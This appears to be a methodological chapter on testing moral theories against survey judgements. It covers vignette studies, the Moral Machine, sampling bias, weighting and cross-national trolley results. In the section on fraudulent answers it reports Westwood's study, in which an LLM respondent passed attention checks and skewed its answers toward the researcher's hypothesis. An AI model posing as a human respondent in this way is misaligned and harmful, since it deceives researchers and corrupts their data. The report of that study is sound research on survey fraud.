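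In one of the surviving stories, a man who may have syphilis has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her. He either tells her what the doctor suspects or lies about it. Two weeks later, either he turns out to be healthy, or he is ill and she has the first symptoms. In the other story, a jewel thief hijacks a small aeroplane. A martial arts instructor wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the jewels. The instructor either calms the thief or cripples him, and everyone else on board then lives or dies. Respondents rated how morally acceptable the main character's act was on a scale from 1 to 10.

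Respondents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, answered as the model predicted, but the order of importance differed between the stories. When 786 people each rated one version of each story, telling the truth about the syphilis raised the rating by 4.2 points, loyalty by 2.1 and the healthy outcome by 1.2. In the aeroplane story, survival raised it by 2.9 points, calming the thief by 1.5 and good motives by 0.5. A researcher might have concluded from the syphilis story alone that the public thinks like deontologists, or from the aeroplane story alone that it thinks like consequentialists.

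Dubljević and colleagues meant the stories to differ in their stakes, but they acknowledge that some other difference between the situations, rather than the stakes, might explain the change. In the aeroplane story, for example, the bad deed is crippling an armed hijacker, and many people would deny that this breaks any duty.

The two stories provide very little information about the effect of character in general. The effect was 2.05 points in one story and 0.50 in the other, an average of about 1.28. If the stories were a random sample, the standard error of that average would be half the gap between them, or 0.77. With only two values, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, so it would run from about −8.6 to 11.1. The upper end exceeds the largest possible effect on this scale, which is 9 points.

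The components also affected each other. In an earlier experiment, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. When the wife fell ill, loyalty raised the man's rating by about 1.1 points if he had lied and 2.3 if he had told the truth. Interviews suggested why, as several people remarked that a loyal husband who told this lie might have lacked a chance to cheat. Researchers can't stop readers from inferring one feature from another, even when they vary the words independently.

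### Ethicists, students and ordinary driving

*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to ordinary driving. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is taking a child to school, either stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and either arrives on time or has a minor crash. In the other, a man who is kind or cruel to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet, obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident. Pflanzer and colleagues analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Across both stories, all three components had the predicted effects, and keeping the rules mattered most. But the pet story on its own showed no significant effects, and they dropped it from their later tests.

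In September 2026, the group behind the hybrid method of collecting and debiasing intuitions published two further studies. For *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) invited nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and recruited 796. They excluded 208 people for leaving too much blank, 96 for giving almost the same answer throughout, and 35 whom the survey software flagged as possible bots. Of the remaining 457, 231 read slightly adapted versions of the two driving stories, and 226 watched them as computer-animated clips. Each person judged one version of each story.

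For the other study, Cecchini and colleagues recruited 206 students with no formal background in moral philosophy and analysed data from 146 of them. The students sat in a room with a 360-degree screen and each judged 15 clips drawn from five driving or crowd-control stories.

The table shows how many points the good version of each component added to the average rating, on scales from 1 to 10.

| Study | Respondents and material | Character | Deed | Outcome |
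|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubljević and colleagues | 525 online respondents, syphilis, all versions | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Dubljević and colleagues | 786 online respondents, syphilis, one version | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Dubljević and colleagues | The same 786, aeroplane, one version | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| Pflanzer and colleagues | 274 philosophers, driving, text | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| Cecchini and colleagues | 231 ethicists, driving, text | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
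| Cecchini and colleagues | 226 ethicists, driving, video | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| Cecchini and colleagues | 146 students, immersive video, own view | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Across both formats, character moved the ethicists' ratings by 2.39 points, outcome by 1.05 and rule-keeping by a negligible 0.14. The last figure is an average of two large, opposite effects. Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rules 1.37 points higher than those who kept them, while ethicists who watched the clips rated them 1.66 points lower. A Bayesian comparison favoured no overall effect by more than 12 to 1, which on its own would wrongly suggest that ethicists ignore traffic rules.

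Nobody has explained the reversal. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have treated passing a stop sign as a breach of mere convention, or imagined circumstances that excused it. But philosophers in the 2025 study read nearly the same words and rated rule-keeping 2.73 points higher, a gap of 4.1 points between two fairly similar groups. The cause could be small changes in wording, a difference between the samples or an error in one of the datasets. Until someone repeats the experiment, theorists should not rely on the effect of rule-keeping in either direction.

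The strong effect of character is easier to explain, and it is less impressive than it looks because the clips varied character far more than the other factors. They opened with an abusive parent or a man being violent to a dog, whereas the broken rule was minor and the crash was not lethal. The comparison therefore shows that child abuse counted for more than a yellow-light violation, and a story about a slightly impatient driver who causes a serious crash might produce the opposite order. Cecchini and colleagues recommend using subtler differences of character in future. Their analysis also models respondents, but not stories, as random effects, so the standard error of 0.14 for the effect of character indicates how much the estimate might change with other ethicists, not with other stories.

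The students did judge five stories, and all three components had the predicted effects, but their study left out the versions in which all three components were good or all three were bad. In the six that remained, a good driver did the wrong thing in two versions out of three and a bad driver in only one, so the components were not independent. The statistical model can separate their effects if they add together, but in the syphilis story they did not.

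We can't attribute the differences between the ethicists and the students to expertise, because the format, the number of clips per person and most of the stories also changed. In both samples, a shocking character strongly affected judgement, but neither is a random sample of ethicists or of the public.

### What the agreement between ethicists supports

Both studies also tested whether people's judgements matched their preferred theory, for example whether consequentialists gave more weight to the crash. Ethicists who preferred different theories did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to any component. Cecchini and colleagues conclude that ethicists tend to agree about ordinary driving despite endorsing different theories, and that this agreement makes it more feasible to base the decisions of self-driving cars on shared judgements.

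Groups can disagree even when a study finds no significant difference between them, so it matters how large a disagreement the study could have detected. The standard error for character was 0.14 points in the whole sample. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about 0.24 for a group a third of that size, and about 0.34 for the difference between two such groups. On these estimates, virtue ethicists would have had to give character roughly one point more weight than consequentialists did for the study to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. The result makes a very large split unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

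The measure of people's theories was also crude. Ethicists rated 11 statements about what matters to them in judging a situation, such as whether the people involved have good or bad intentions, and their highest score determined their label. Dubljević and colleagues compared an earlier version of this questionnaire with philosophers' self-descriptions and found correlations of only 0.40 to 0.48. The label also depends on how people are sorted. The ethicists in the 2026 study divided into nearly equal thirds, but Pflanzer and colleagues, using another statistical procedure on the same 11 statements, classified 58% of their philosophers as virtue ethicists. Mislabelling people tends to hide real differences between groups.

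The students provide stronger statistical evidence. Some theory groups gave higher personal ratings than others overall, but a Bayesian comparison favoured, by more than 60 to 1, a model in which changing the version of a story affected every group alike. However, a student's questionnaire answers are not a considered commitment to a theory. The aeroplane story also provides contrary evidence, because people who scored higher on consequentialism gave significantly more weight to whether the passengers survived. Cecchini and colleagues themselves suggest that ethicists may agree about yellow lights because so little is at stake.

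If the agreement is real, it would support testing theories against experts' answers, because it suggests that these ethicists met Rawls's condition of not consciously applying a principle. It would not show that the theories themselves agree, since a consequentialist can react to an abusive parent in a way that consequentialism does not justify.

### Wording the question

The researcher must also decide what to ask about each case. "Is it permissible to throw the switch?" and "Must the bystander throw it?" test different parts of a theory. The fewest-deaths theory implies that he must, because doing nothing would leave more people dead. The theory that allows people to divert an existing threat implies only that he may. Both theories predict "yes" to the first question, so only the second can distinguish them. "Acceptable" is less precise than either "permissible" or "must", since a person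 might call an act acceptable because it was understandable, yet still think it wrong.

Participants in all the studies of the Agent-Deed-Consequence model rated how morally acceptable the act was, and these ratings are hard to translate into verdicts of right or wrong. Ethicists who read the driving stories gave rule-breakers an average of 5.17 and rule-keepers 3.79. Both averages are below 5.5, the middle of the scale, so ethicists preferred the rule-breakers without clearly approving of them. To test a theory that calls acts right or wrong against such ratings, researchers must first decide which ratings count as "wrong".

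The studies also asked every respondent for two ratings, one "for you personally" and one "for society". A respondent might read the second as asking what most people would accept, which would be a prediction rather than a moral judgement. Online respondents gave almost the same answer to both, with correlations above 0.9, and so did the ethicists. Students gave higher personal ratings than social ones (5.7 against 5.2), and Cecchini and colleagues analysed the two separately. A researcher who wants respondents' own judgements should ask only for those, or at least check that the two ratings agree before averaging them.

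Instead of a rating, she could ask for a choice. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. Choices are quick to make, and a statistician with enough of them can estimate how much each feature counts. But a person who chooses to spare the child over the adult may think both options permissible, or both wrong, and a forced choice doesn't show this. Ranking several options also doesn't show which ones people consider permissible. Ratings can show that two options are equally good, but people use scales differently, so two people with the same view may give a 7 and a 5. This matters less if each person rates several versions, because a lenient person is lenient about all of them. However, someone who sees all eight versions will probably notice what is changing. Showing each person one version avoids that problem but needs more respondents. For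 the syphilis story, both methods put the components in the same order.

The order of the cases can affect the answers, even among philosophers, so researchers usually randomise it. They vary the order of information within a case less often. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports recency effects, in which people give more weight to what they read last. The driving stories presented character first, then the deed, then the outcome, so part of each component's effect could be due to its position.

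A related problem is framing, since the same act can be described as "five people will be saved" or "one person will die". Cecchini and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis as evidence that dilemmas about sacrificing people are especially sensitive to wording. Researchers can measure this effect by writing both descriptions and assigning them to participants at random. Evidence on how the method of presentation affects judgements is less consistent. One earlier study suggested that immersive displays lead to more consequentialist judgements, but another, which compared text, desktop video and virtual reality, found no significant difference in traffic dilemmas.

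Finally, the researcher needs to know whether people understood the case. Many surveys check only whether they were paying attention. Dubljević and colleagues, for example, used a trick question about favourite colours and excluded the 21 of 568 people who failed it. But someone can pay close attention and still doubt that the man on the footbridge is heavy enough to stop a trolley. It is better to ask respondents what they thought would happen, and to ask after they give their verdict so that the question does not influence it. Interviews before the survey also help, as they did with the two stories that people could not follow.

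Excluding respondents risks discarding sincere answers. Pflanzer and colleagues removed 32 philosophers for giving the same answer to every item on a scale, which usually suggests carelessness, but they admit that it could reflect firm conviction. A philosopher who believes that none of the drivers did anything wrong would give the same answers as someone who clicks through without reading. Researchers should therefore fix their exclusion rules in advance and report the results with and without the excluded respondents.

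## Sampling the public

The researcher in the Canadian example drew 100 adults at random from a complete list, and all of them replied. In a real survey, she probably could not get such a list, many of the people she contacted would not answer, and those who answered might judge differently from those who didn't. How much these problems matter depends on whom she wants to describe.

### Naming the population

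"The public" is too vague to sample, so a researcher needs to define the population precisely enough to determine whether any particular person belongs to it. "Canadian adults", for example, doesn't specify whether permanent residents who are not citizens, or people in prisons and care homes, are included. The definition should also include a date, because moral opinion changes.

The purpose of the survey usually settles these questions. For example, a hospital that wants to give people a fair say in who gets kidneys should ask everyone who might need one, not only its current patients.

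A sampling frame is the list or procedure from which a researcher draws respondents, and it will rarely match the population exactly. An electoral register omits non-citizens, and a list of postal addresses omits people who sleep rough. A commercial online panel omits nearly everyone, because few people sign up to answer surveys. A survey on a website open to anyone has no sampling frame. Before collecting answers, the researcher should write down who is missing and consider whether those people are likely to judge her cases differently.

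### Random samples, quota samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares such sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the pot well, one spoonful is enough, however large the pot. Probability samples are slow and expensive because researchers have to pursue the particular people they selected, often with several letters or visits. Some survey organisations reduce the cost by recruiting a panel at random and questioning the same people many times.

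Non-response weakens even these samples. Suppose 60% of the people she selected reply, and 80% of them say that the bystander may divert the trolley. The true share could be anywhere from 48%, if everyone who did not reply would have said no, to 88%, if they would all have said yes. It is probably much closer to 80% than to either limit, but she has to argue for that because random selection no longer guarantees it.

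In a quota sample, the researcher or the panel company accepts people until the sample contains the right number of women, of people over 58 and so on. Such samples are representative only on the characteristics that have quotas, though companies sell them simply as "representative". Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, used an American and a British quota sample from the online panel Prolific, which they more accurately call "quasi-representative". The quotas for age, gender and ethnicity were based on the national populations. Recruiting about 1,500 people in each country took a week or less. But the panel ran short of older people, so Bigman and Gray relaxed the age quotas after a few days, and the American sample ended up with 328 people over 58 instead of 467. They then excluded 647 of the 3,003 respondents for failing at least one of three attention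 checks. If older or less educated people fail such checks more often, the exclusions undo some of the matching.

| | Probability sample | Quota sample from an online panel | Volunteer website |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people get in | The researcher selects them by chance | They join a panel and take the survey before the quotas fill | They hear about the site and visit it |
| Cost | High for each respondent, and slow | Low, and often finished within days | Building and publicising the site, then almost nothing for each respondent |
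| What it can claim | An estimate for the population with a margin of error, if non-response is harmless | The same, if panel members judge like other people of their age, sex and ethnicity | An account of its visitors, and of others only with strong assumptions |

Researchers can use any of these samples to compare responses to two versions of a case, if they randomly assign which version each participant sees. The result then holds for the participants, though the difference might be larger or smaller among other people. A cheap sample is therefore enough for a psychologist who wants to know whether wording matters at all, but not for someone who wants to know what share of Canadians think an act is permissible.

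### The Moral Machine

One of the largest collections of moral judgements comes from volunteers who visited a website. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe the site in *The Moral Machine experiment*. They opened it in June 2016 and eventually offered it in ten languages. Visitors see a self-driving car that will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and they click on the outcome they prefer.

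Each group contains one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Visitors judge 13 dilemmas in a session. Two dilemmas test each of six contrasts: male or female, young or old, fit or overweight, high or low status, human or pet, and more or fewer characters. The last dilemma is entirely random. The program also varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This factorial design allows about 26 million dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey. By December 2017, 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

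For each contrast, Awad and colleagues calculated how often visitors spared characters with one feature and subtracted how often they spared characters with the opposite feature, averaging over everything else. The difference between young and old was 0.49. Each choice spares one group and kills the other, so the two rates add up to 1, and visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. The difference between staying on course and swerving was only 0.06, so visitors chose to stay on course about 53% of the time.

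Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who were crossing legally, people of high status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. Their weakest preference was for staying on course. When Awad and colleagues compared single characters, they found that respondents spared criminals less often than dogs.

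They also computed the nine preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used an algorithm to group similar countries, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also showed a stronger preference than the other two for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

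The "global" preferences obscure differences between these clusters. The worldwide figures pool every decision, so each country counts in proportion to its number of visitors, which ranged from 101 to 448,125 among the countries that Awad and colleagues compared. Savulescu and colleagues point out that even the top three global preferences are not the top three everywhere. In the Eastern cluster, sparing the law-abiding mattered more than sparing the young.

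### Who the volunteers were

About 586,000 of the 2.3 million users gave details about themselves. Only 27% were women, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues knew little more about the other three quarters than their country.

Awad and colleagues checked whether the imbalance affected the results. They reweighted the answers of American volunteers who had given their details so that age, gender, income and education matched the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The preferences kept their direction and order, except for the very weak one concerning pedestrians and passengers. The check was not very demanding, however. When the researchers divided the volunteers in two by each of six characteristics, such as gender and religiosity, both halves always leaned the same way, so reweighting could change the size of a preference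 but could hardly reverse it. The check also covered only one country, and could not correct for whatever leads someone to visit a website about self-driving cars.

Awad and colleagues offer the national patterns as further support. The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, the more its volunteers' answers differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Random clicking would not produce this correlation. But if young, educated men dominate the sample everywhere, their shared peculiarities will affect every country's figures but not the differences between countries. The correlation is therefore better evidence of how countries differ than of what their people prefer.

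"The Moral Machine Experiment" says that policymakers should not take its data as the final word, and adds that its sample is arguably close to the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars. That may be right, and a car maker would want to know what such people think. But the researchers named this population after seeing who had taken part, and it leaves out most of the pedestrians whom the cars might hit.

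### What the critics objected to

Much of the criticism concerns the question visitors were asked, and would apply even if the sample were perfect. Visitors had to choose whom to kill, and could not say that the car should ignore a feature. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned panel members to either a similar forced choice or a version with a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose to treat the sexes equally. In a separate study of 993 people, 89.9% preferred to allow a car that ignored age, gender and status over one that took them into account.

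Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray used less flattering wording in another study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high on most of them, with 92.6% still wanting the car to ignore gender. The reply also describes sliders that let 585,531 Moral Machine users set how much each feature should count, with equal treatment in the middle. The preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for the law-abiding remained strong. For gender and fitness, where the original preferences had been weak, the most common answer was equality. The slider answers differed clearly from the earlier choices only on social status, where people who had tended to save executives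 said that status should not count. But each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices.

Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results closely match those of the Moral Machine, although their samples had roughly equal numbers of men and women and far more older people than the Moral Machine's. The Moral Machine's main findings therefore do not seem to depend on its volunteers being mostly young men. They could still depend on something that Prolific's members and the website's visitors share, such as a liking for online questionnaires.

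Other critics reject the project's premise. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that trolley cases misstate the question that self-driving cars raise. John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), attacks the inference from what the public prefers to how cars should be programmed. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, worry about how the project affects acceptance of the technology. Savulescu and colleagues add that nobody asked visitors whether a car should favour their own ethnic group, religion or nationality. Many people probably have such preferences, but policymakers should not act on a preference for one's own ethnic group, however representative the sample.

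### Why a million volunteers can be worth 160 people

Suppose one million of a country's 250 million adults volunteer to judge a case, and about half approve of the act. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but it assumes that chance alone decided who answered. Meng worked out what happens when that assumption is false.

Let *f* be the share of the population that answers, σ the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and *r* the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and the answer a person would give. If approvers are more likely to take part, *r* is positive. Meng's identity is

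error = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

where the error is the sample average minus the population average. The proof is short. Give each person a 1 if they answer and a 0 if they don't. The error equals the covariance between these numbers and people's opinions, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. It holds exactly, as long as people report their opinions truthfully.

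A random sample of *m* people has a typical squared error of about σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

*m* ≈ (*f*/(1 − *f*)) / *r*²

For the million volunteers, *f* is 0.004 and *f*/(1 − *f*) is 0.00402. If *r* is 0.005, then *r*² is 0.000025 and *m* is about 160.

If exactly half the population approves, a correlation of 0.005 means that 4.3 in every 1,000 approvers volunteer, compared with 3.7 in every 1,000 disapprovers. The sample then shows 54% approval instead of 50%, an error of almost four points, or 40 times the stated margin. If approvers remained more willing to take part in the same proportion, a survey with a second million volunteers would still show 54%, with an even smaller margin of error. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

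In a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election, he found a correlation of about that size, with Trump's supporters slightly less likely to report their choice. If *r* is −0.005, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Bradley, Meng and others reported in a 2021 paper that large unrepresentative surveys had substantially overestimated Covid-19 vaccination in the United States.

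In both examples, researchers could compare the surveys with an election result or official records. There is no official count of how many people think it permissible to divert a trolley, and researchers cannot calculate *r* from the sample alone, because everyone in it answered. They can still try several plausible values. If *r* is 0.001, the million volunteers are as informative as about 4,000 randomly chosen people, and if it is 0.01, they are as informative as 40.

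The same reasoning shows which of the Moral Machine's findings to trust. The preference for staying on course was 53% to 47%, so a four-point error could reverse it. The preference for sparing the young was about 75% to 25%. For the public to be equally divided, people who would spare the young would have to be three times as likely to visit the site as people who would spare the old, which is hard to believe.

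### Weighting

Researchers often try to correct an unbalanced sample by counting some respondents more than others. Suppose graduates make up 35% of a population but 70% of a sample. If 80% of the graduates and 50% of the others approve of an act, the raw approval figure is 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 50% = 71%. Using the population's shares instead gives 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 50% = 60.5%. This is equivalent to giving each graduate a weight of 0.35/0.70 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.65/0.30, or about 2.17.

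The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the 300 people without degrees. A common rule for the equivalent sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,583, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 630 equally weighted respondents. That loss of precision is worthwhile if the raw figure was wrong by ten points. With more extreme weights, a handful of people can determine the result, so researchers often cap the weights and accept a little bias.

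Weighting cannot correct a bias within the groups. In the example, it relies on the assumption that graduates who answered judge like graduates who did not. Suppose the survey attracted enthusiasts, and only 65% of all graduates and 40% of everyone else approve. The true figure is then 0.35 × 65% + 0.65 × 40%, or about 49%, but the weighted estimate is still 60.5%. Most of the population disapproves, and the researcher could not discover this from the answers alone.

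She can make the assumption more plausible by weighting on characteristics that predict both the moral judgement and the decision to answer. For a question about euthanasia, religion probably matters more than region. But she can weight on a characteristic only if she asked about it and knows its distribution in the population, which official statistics seldom provide for traits such as enjoyment of moral puzzles.

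### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Dividing respondents by several characteristics quickly makes the groups too small for simple weighting. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education and Canada's 13 provinces and territories make 624 groups, and a survey of 1,000 people will leave many of them empty. Multilevel regression with poststratification addresses this by using data from similar groups to help estimate each group's opinion.

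The researcher first obtains the number of people in each of the 624 groups, usually from a census. She needs the combined counts, such as the number of women in Manitoba aged 30 to 39 who have a degree, not just separate totals for women and for Manitoba.

She then fits a regression that predicts a person's answer from sex, age, education and province. The regression is *multilevel* because it treats the provinces as varying around a common average and estimates from the data how much they vary. This pulls the estimates for small provinces towards the average. Suppose 60% of Canadians approve, and nine of the ten respondents from Prince Edward Island do. If provinces typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points, a simple version of the calculation gives the national figure a weight of 1/0.05² = 400. The island's figure gets a weight of 10/0.24 ≈ 42, where 0.24 is the variance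 of individual answers. The estimate for the island is then (42 × 90% + 400 × 60%)/442, or about 63%. With 400 respondents from the island instead of ten, it would be about 84%.

Next she uses the regression to predict the share who approve in every group, including groups with no respondents. If no older male graduates in Yukon responded, the prediction for them combines the model's estimates for older people, men, graduates and Yukon. In the last step, *poststratification*, she multiplies each group's predicted share by its population, adds up the results and divides by the total population. Doing the same with only one province's groups gives an estimate for that province.

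The method makes better use of a small or lopsided sample than simple weighting, but its predictions for groups with few respondents depend on the model. If older graduates differ from other people in a way the regression omits, the prediction for them will be wrong. The method also assumes, as simple weighting does, that people who answer resemble the others in their group, so dividing the survey of enthusiasts into more groups would not correct its bias.

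### Careless, fraudulent and machine-written answers

All these corrections assume that the answers come from people who read the question. Suppose 80% of attentive people permit diverting the trolley and 20% permit pushing the man, but a fifth of the sample clicks at random. The survey will show 74% and 26%, so the difference between the cases shrinks from 60 points to 48. Random clicking inflates support for unpopular views proportionally more. If 2% of attentive people approve of some cruelty and a tenth of the sample clicks at random, the survey will show about 7% approval, and nearly three quarters of the apparent supporters will have answered without reading.

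Some respondents lie about who they are to get paid. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found social networks where people exchange advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk identification numbers for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. Their answers would be especially damaging to a study of moral judgement, because the cases often differ by small changes in wording.

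Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now produce much more convincing answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that kept a consistent identity throughout a survey. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and could answer questions about a short story it had just read. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

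Such answers would distort a moral survey differently from random clicking. A program that always permits diverting the trolley and always forbids pushing the man would make the public look more united than it is, and would raise the score of any theory that shares its verdicts. (Some researchers deliberately use language models in place of respondents, which is a separate matter.)

Westwood showed that the fraud is possible, but says that no precise measure of its extent exists. He cites one company's estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but that figure covers every kind of fraud. He also cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. This is a concern for surveys that ask respondents to explain their moral judgements, though someone who used AI for the explanation may still have chosen the verdict themselves.

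Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and later papers overstate the danger and treat several risks as one. One member of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their response. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study which found that chatbots are not yet infiltrating this data. Two Prolific employees co-wrote the study, but an outside specialist, Natalia Pinzón, called it rigorous. She thinks organised human fraud is the broader problem. On this evidence, a researcher has more reason to worry about dishonest people than about autonomous programs, though that could change quickly because the programs are cheap to run.

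Attention checks are still worth including because they catch careless people, but passing one no longer shows that a respondent is human. Checks for duplicate accounts and implausible locations can catch some organised fraud, but controlling who enters the survey is better protection. Writing to randomly chosen addresses and giving each household a single-use code makes it much harder for one person to submit hundreds of answers, although an invited person can still paste the question into a chatbot. Verifying identities when people join a panel also helps. Researchers can also interview a small random group in person or by video, and investigate if their verdicts differ from the online ones by more than chance.

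Finally, she can add a few factual questions, such as whether the respondent holds a driving licence, where she knows the population figure and has not used it for weighting. If 75% of adults hold a licence but 90% of her weighted sample say they do, something has gone wrong with the sampling, the weighting or the honesty of the answers. A matching figure is weaker evidence that the sample is representative, since a sample can have the right proportion of licence holders and still contain too many people who would push the man.

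## How judgements differ between populations

The researcher who surveyed 100 Canadians can use the results to describe Canadians, but to test a theory that claims to hold for everyone, she needs to know how much the answers would differ in other countries. The size of the difference depends on which part of the answers the theory predicts. People rank the trolley cases in the same order on average in nearly every country where they have been surveyed, but the share who approve of any one case varies widely between countries.

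Most of what psychologists know about moral judgement comes from studying a small part of humanity. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called these people WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. According to Cognition and Culture's notice of their review, *The weirdest people in the world?*, people from WEIRD societies make up as much as 80% of study participants but only 12% of the world's population, and they are outliers on many measures. Moral theorists have an extra reason to worry, because most of the philosophers whose theories they test come from the same societies. A theory could match a WEIRD sample simply because its author and the respondents grew up with similar assumptions.

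Surveying more countries doesn't guarantee a more varied sample. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* used answers from 6,665 people in 35 countries, but all of them were recruited through universities and their average age was under 22.

### The trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, in which visitors judged the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. For each case, they saw pictures of the two possible outcomes and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" The text was available in ten languages. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people who completed all three cases between June 2017 and March 2019. They included only countries with at least 200 such visitors.

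Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in switch, 72% in loop and 51% in footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues measured the gaps with Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two percentages. They report about 0.10 between switch and loop, and twice that between loop and footbridge. The usual formula, 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂, gives 0.21 and 0.44 for the average percentages, so they may have left out the factor of two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

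Earlier studies had left some doubt about the order of switch and loop. In Many Labs 2, a large replication project, respondents in two of 19 countries slightly preferred loop. But the median sample in those two countries was 39 people per case. If the true shares are 81% for switch and 72% for loop, loop will come out ahead about one time in six when two separate groups of 39 are compared.

The order describes average judgements. A 30-point gap between switch and footbridge could arise if 30% of people would divert the trolley but not push the man, and the other 70% treated the two cases alike. Every country can therefore show the same order even if most people in a typical country treat the two cases alike.

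The sample was also skewed in familiar ways. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. None of the 42 countries is in Africa. Half of these visitors would push, perhaps because approval of pushing has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. If young, educated internet users are more alike across countries than general populations are, the study understates how much countries differ. However, a survey of random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia independently supports the order of switch and loop.

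The level of approval varied much more than the order. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice someone, while Chinese and Japanese visitors were among the least willing in Asia. Earlier researchers who compared the United States with China or Japan may therefore have exaggerated the gap between East and West. Awad and colleagues linked the level of approval to *relational mobility*, the ease with which people can form new relationships. In the 23 countries with data, it correlated with approval at 0.67 for switch, 0.56 for loop and 0.64 for footbridge. They suggest that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, and that losing a friend's trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. But so far, evidence of this distrust comes only from Western societies.

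They also think that basic cognitive processes explain the universal order better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this. Every society needs rules about people laying hands on each other, so people in different places could also have learned similar norms.

### The replication in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested two possible causes of the order by repeating experiments that Greene and others had published in 2009. One was *personal force*, as when an agent pushes someone by hand, and the other was whether the agent intends the harm. They found that personal force affected judgements in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the West, its effect also depended on the agent's intention, but the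 evidence for this in the East and South was inconclusive and changed with the rules for excluding respondents. They found no strong association between people's judgements and how individualist or collectivist they were, which counts against a popular explanation of cultural differences. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, respondents in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice someone in switch than in footbridge.

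A theory that predicts only the order of approval across cases can be consistent with large differences in the level of approval between populations, but many theories don't predict the full order. Under the response model from the Canadian example, people follow the theory except for occasional mistakes, so two cases with the same verdict should get the same approval. The "fewest deaths" theory permits all three sacrifices and the "never kill" theory forbids them all, so neither predicts any order. A ban on using people as a means separates switch from the other two cases, and a ban on personal force separates footbridge from the other two. A theory needs something like both considerations, each counting against the act to some degree, to predict that loop falls in the middle.

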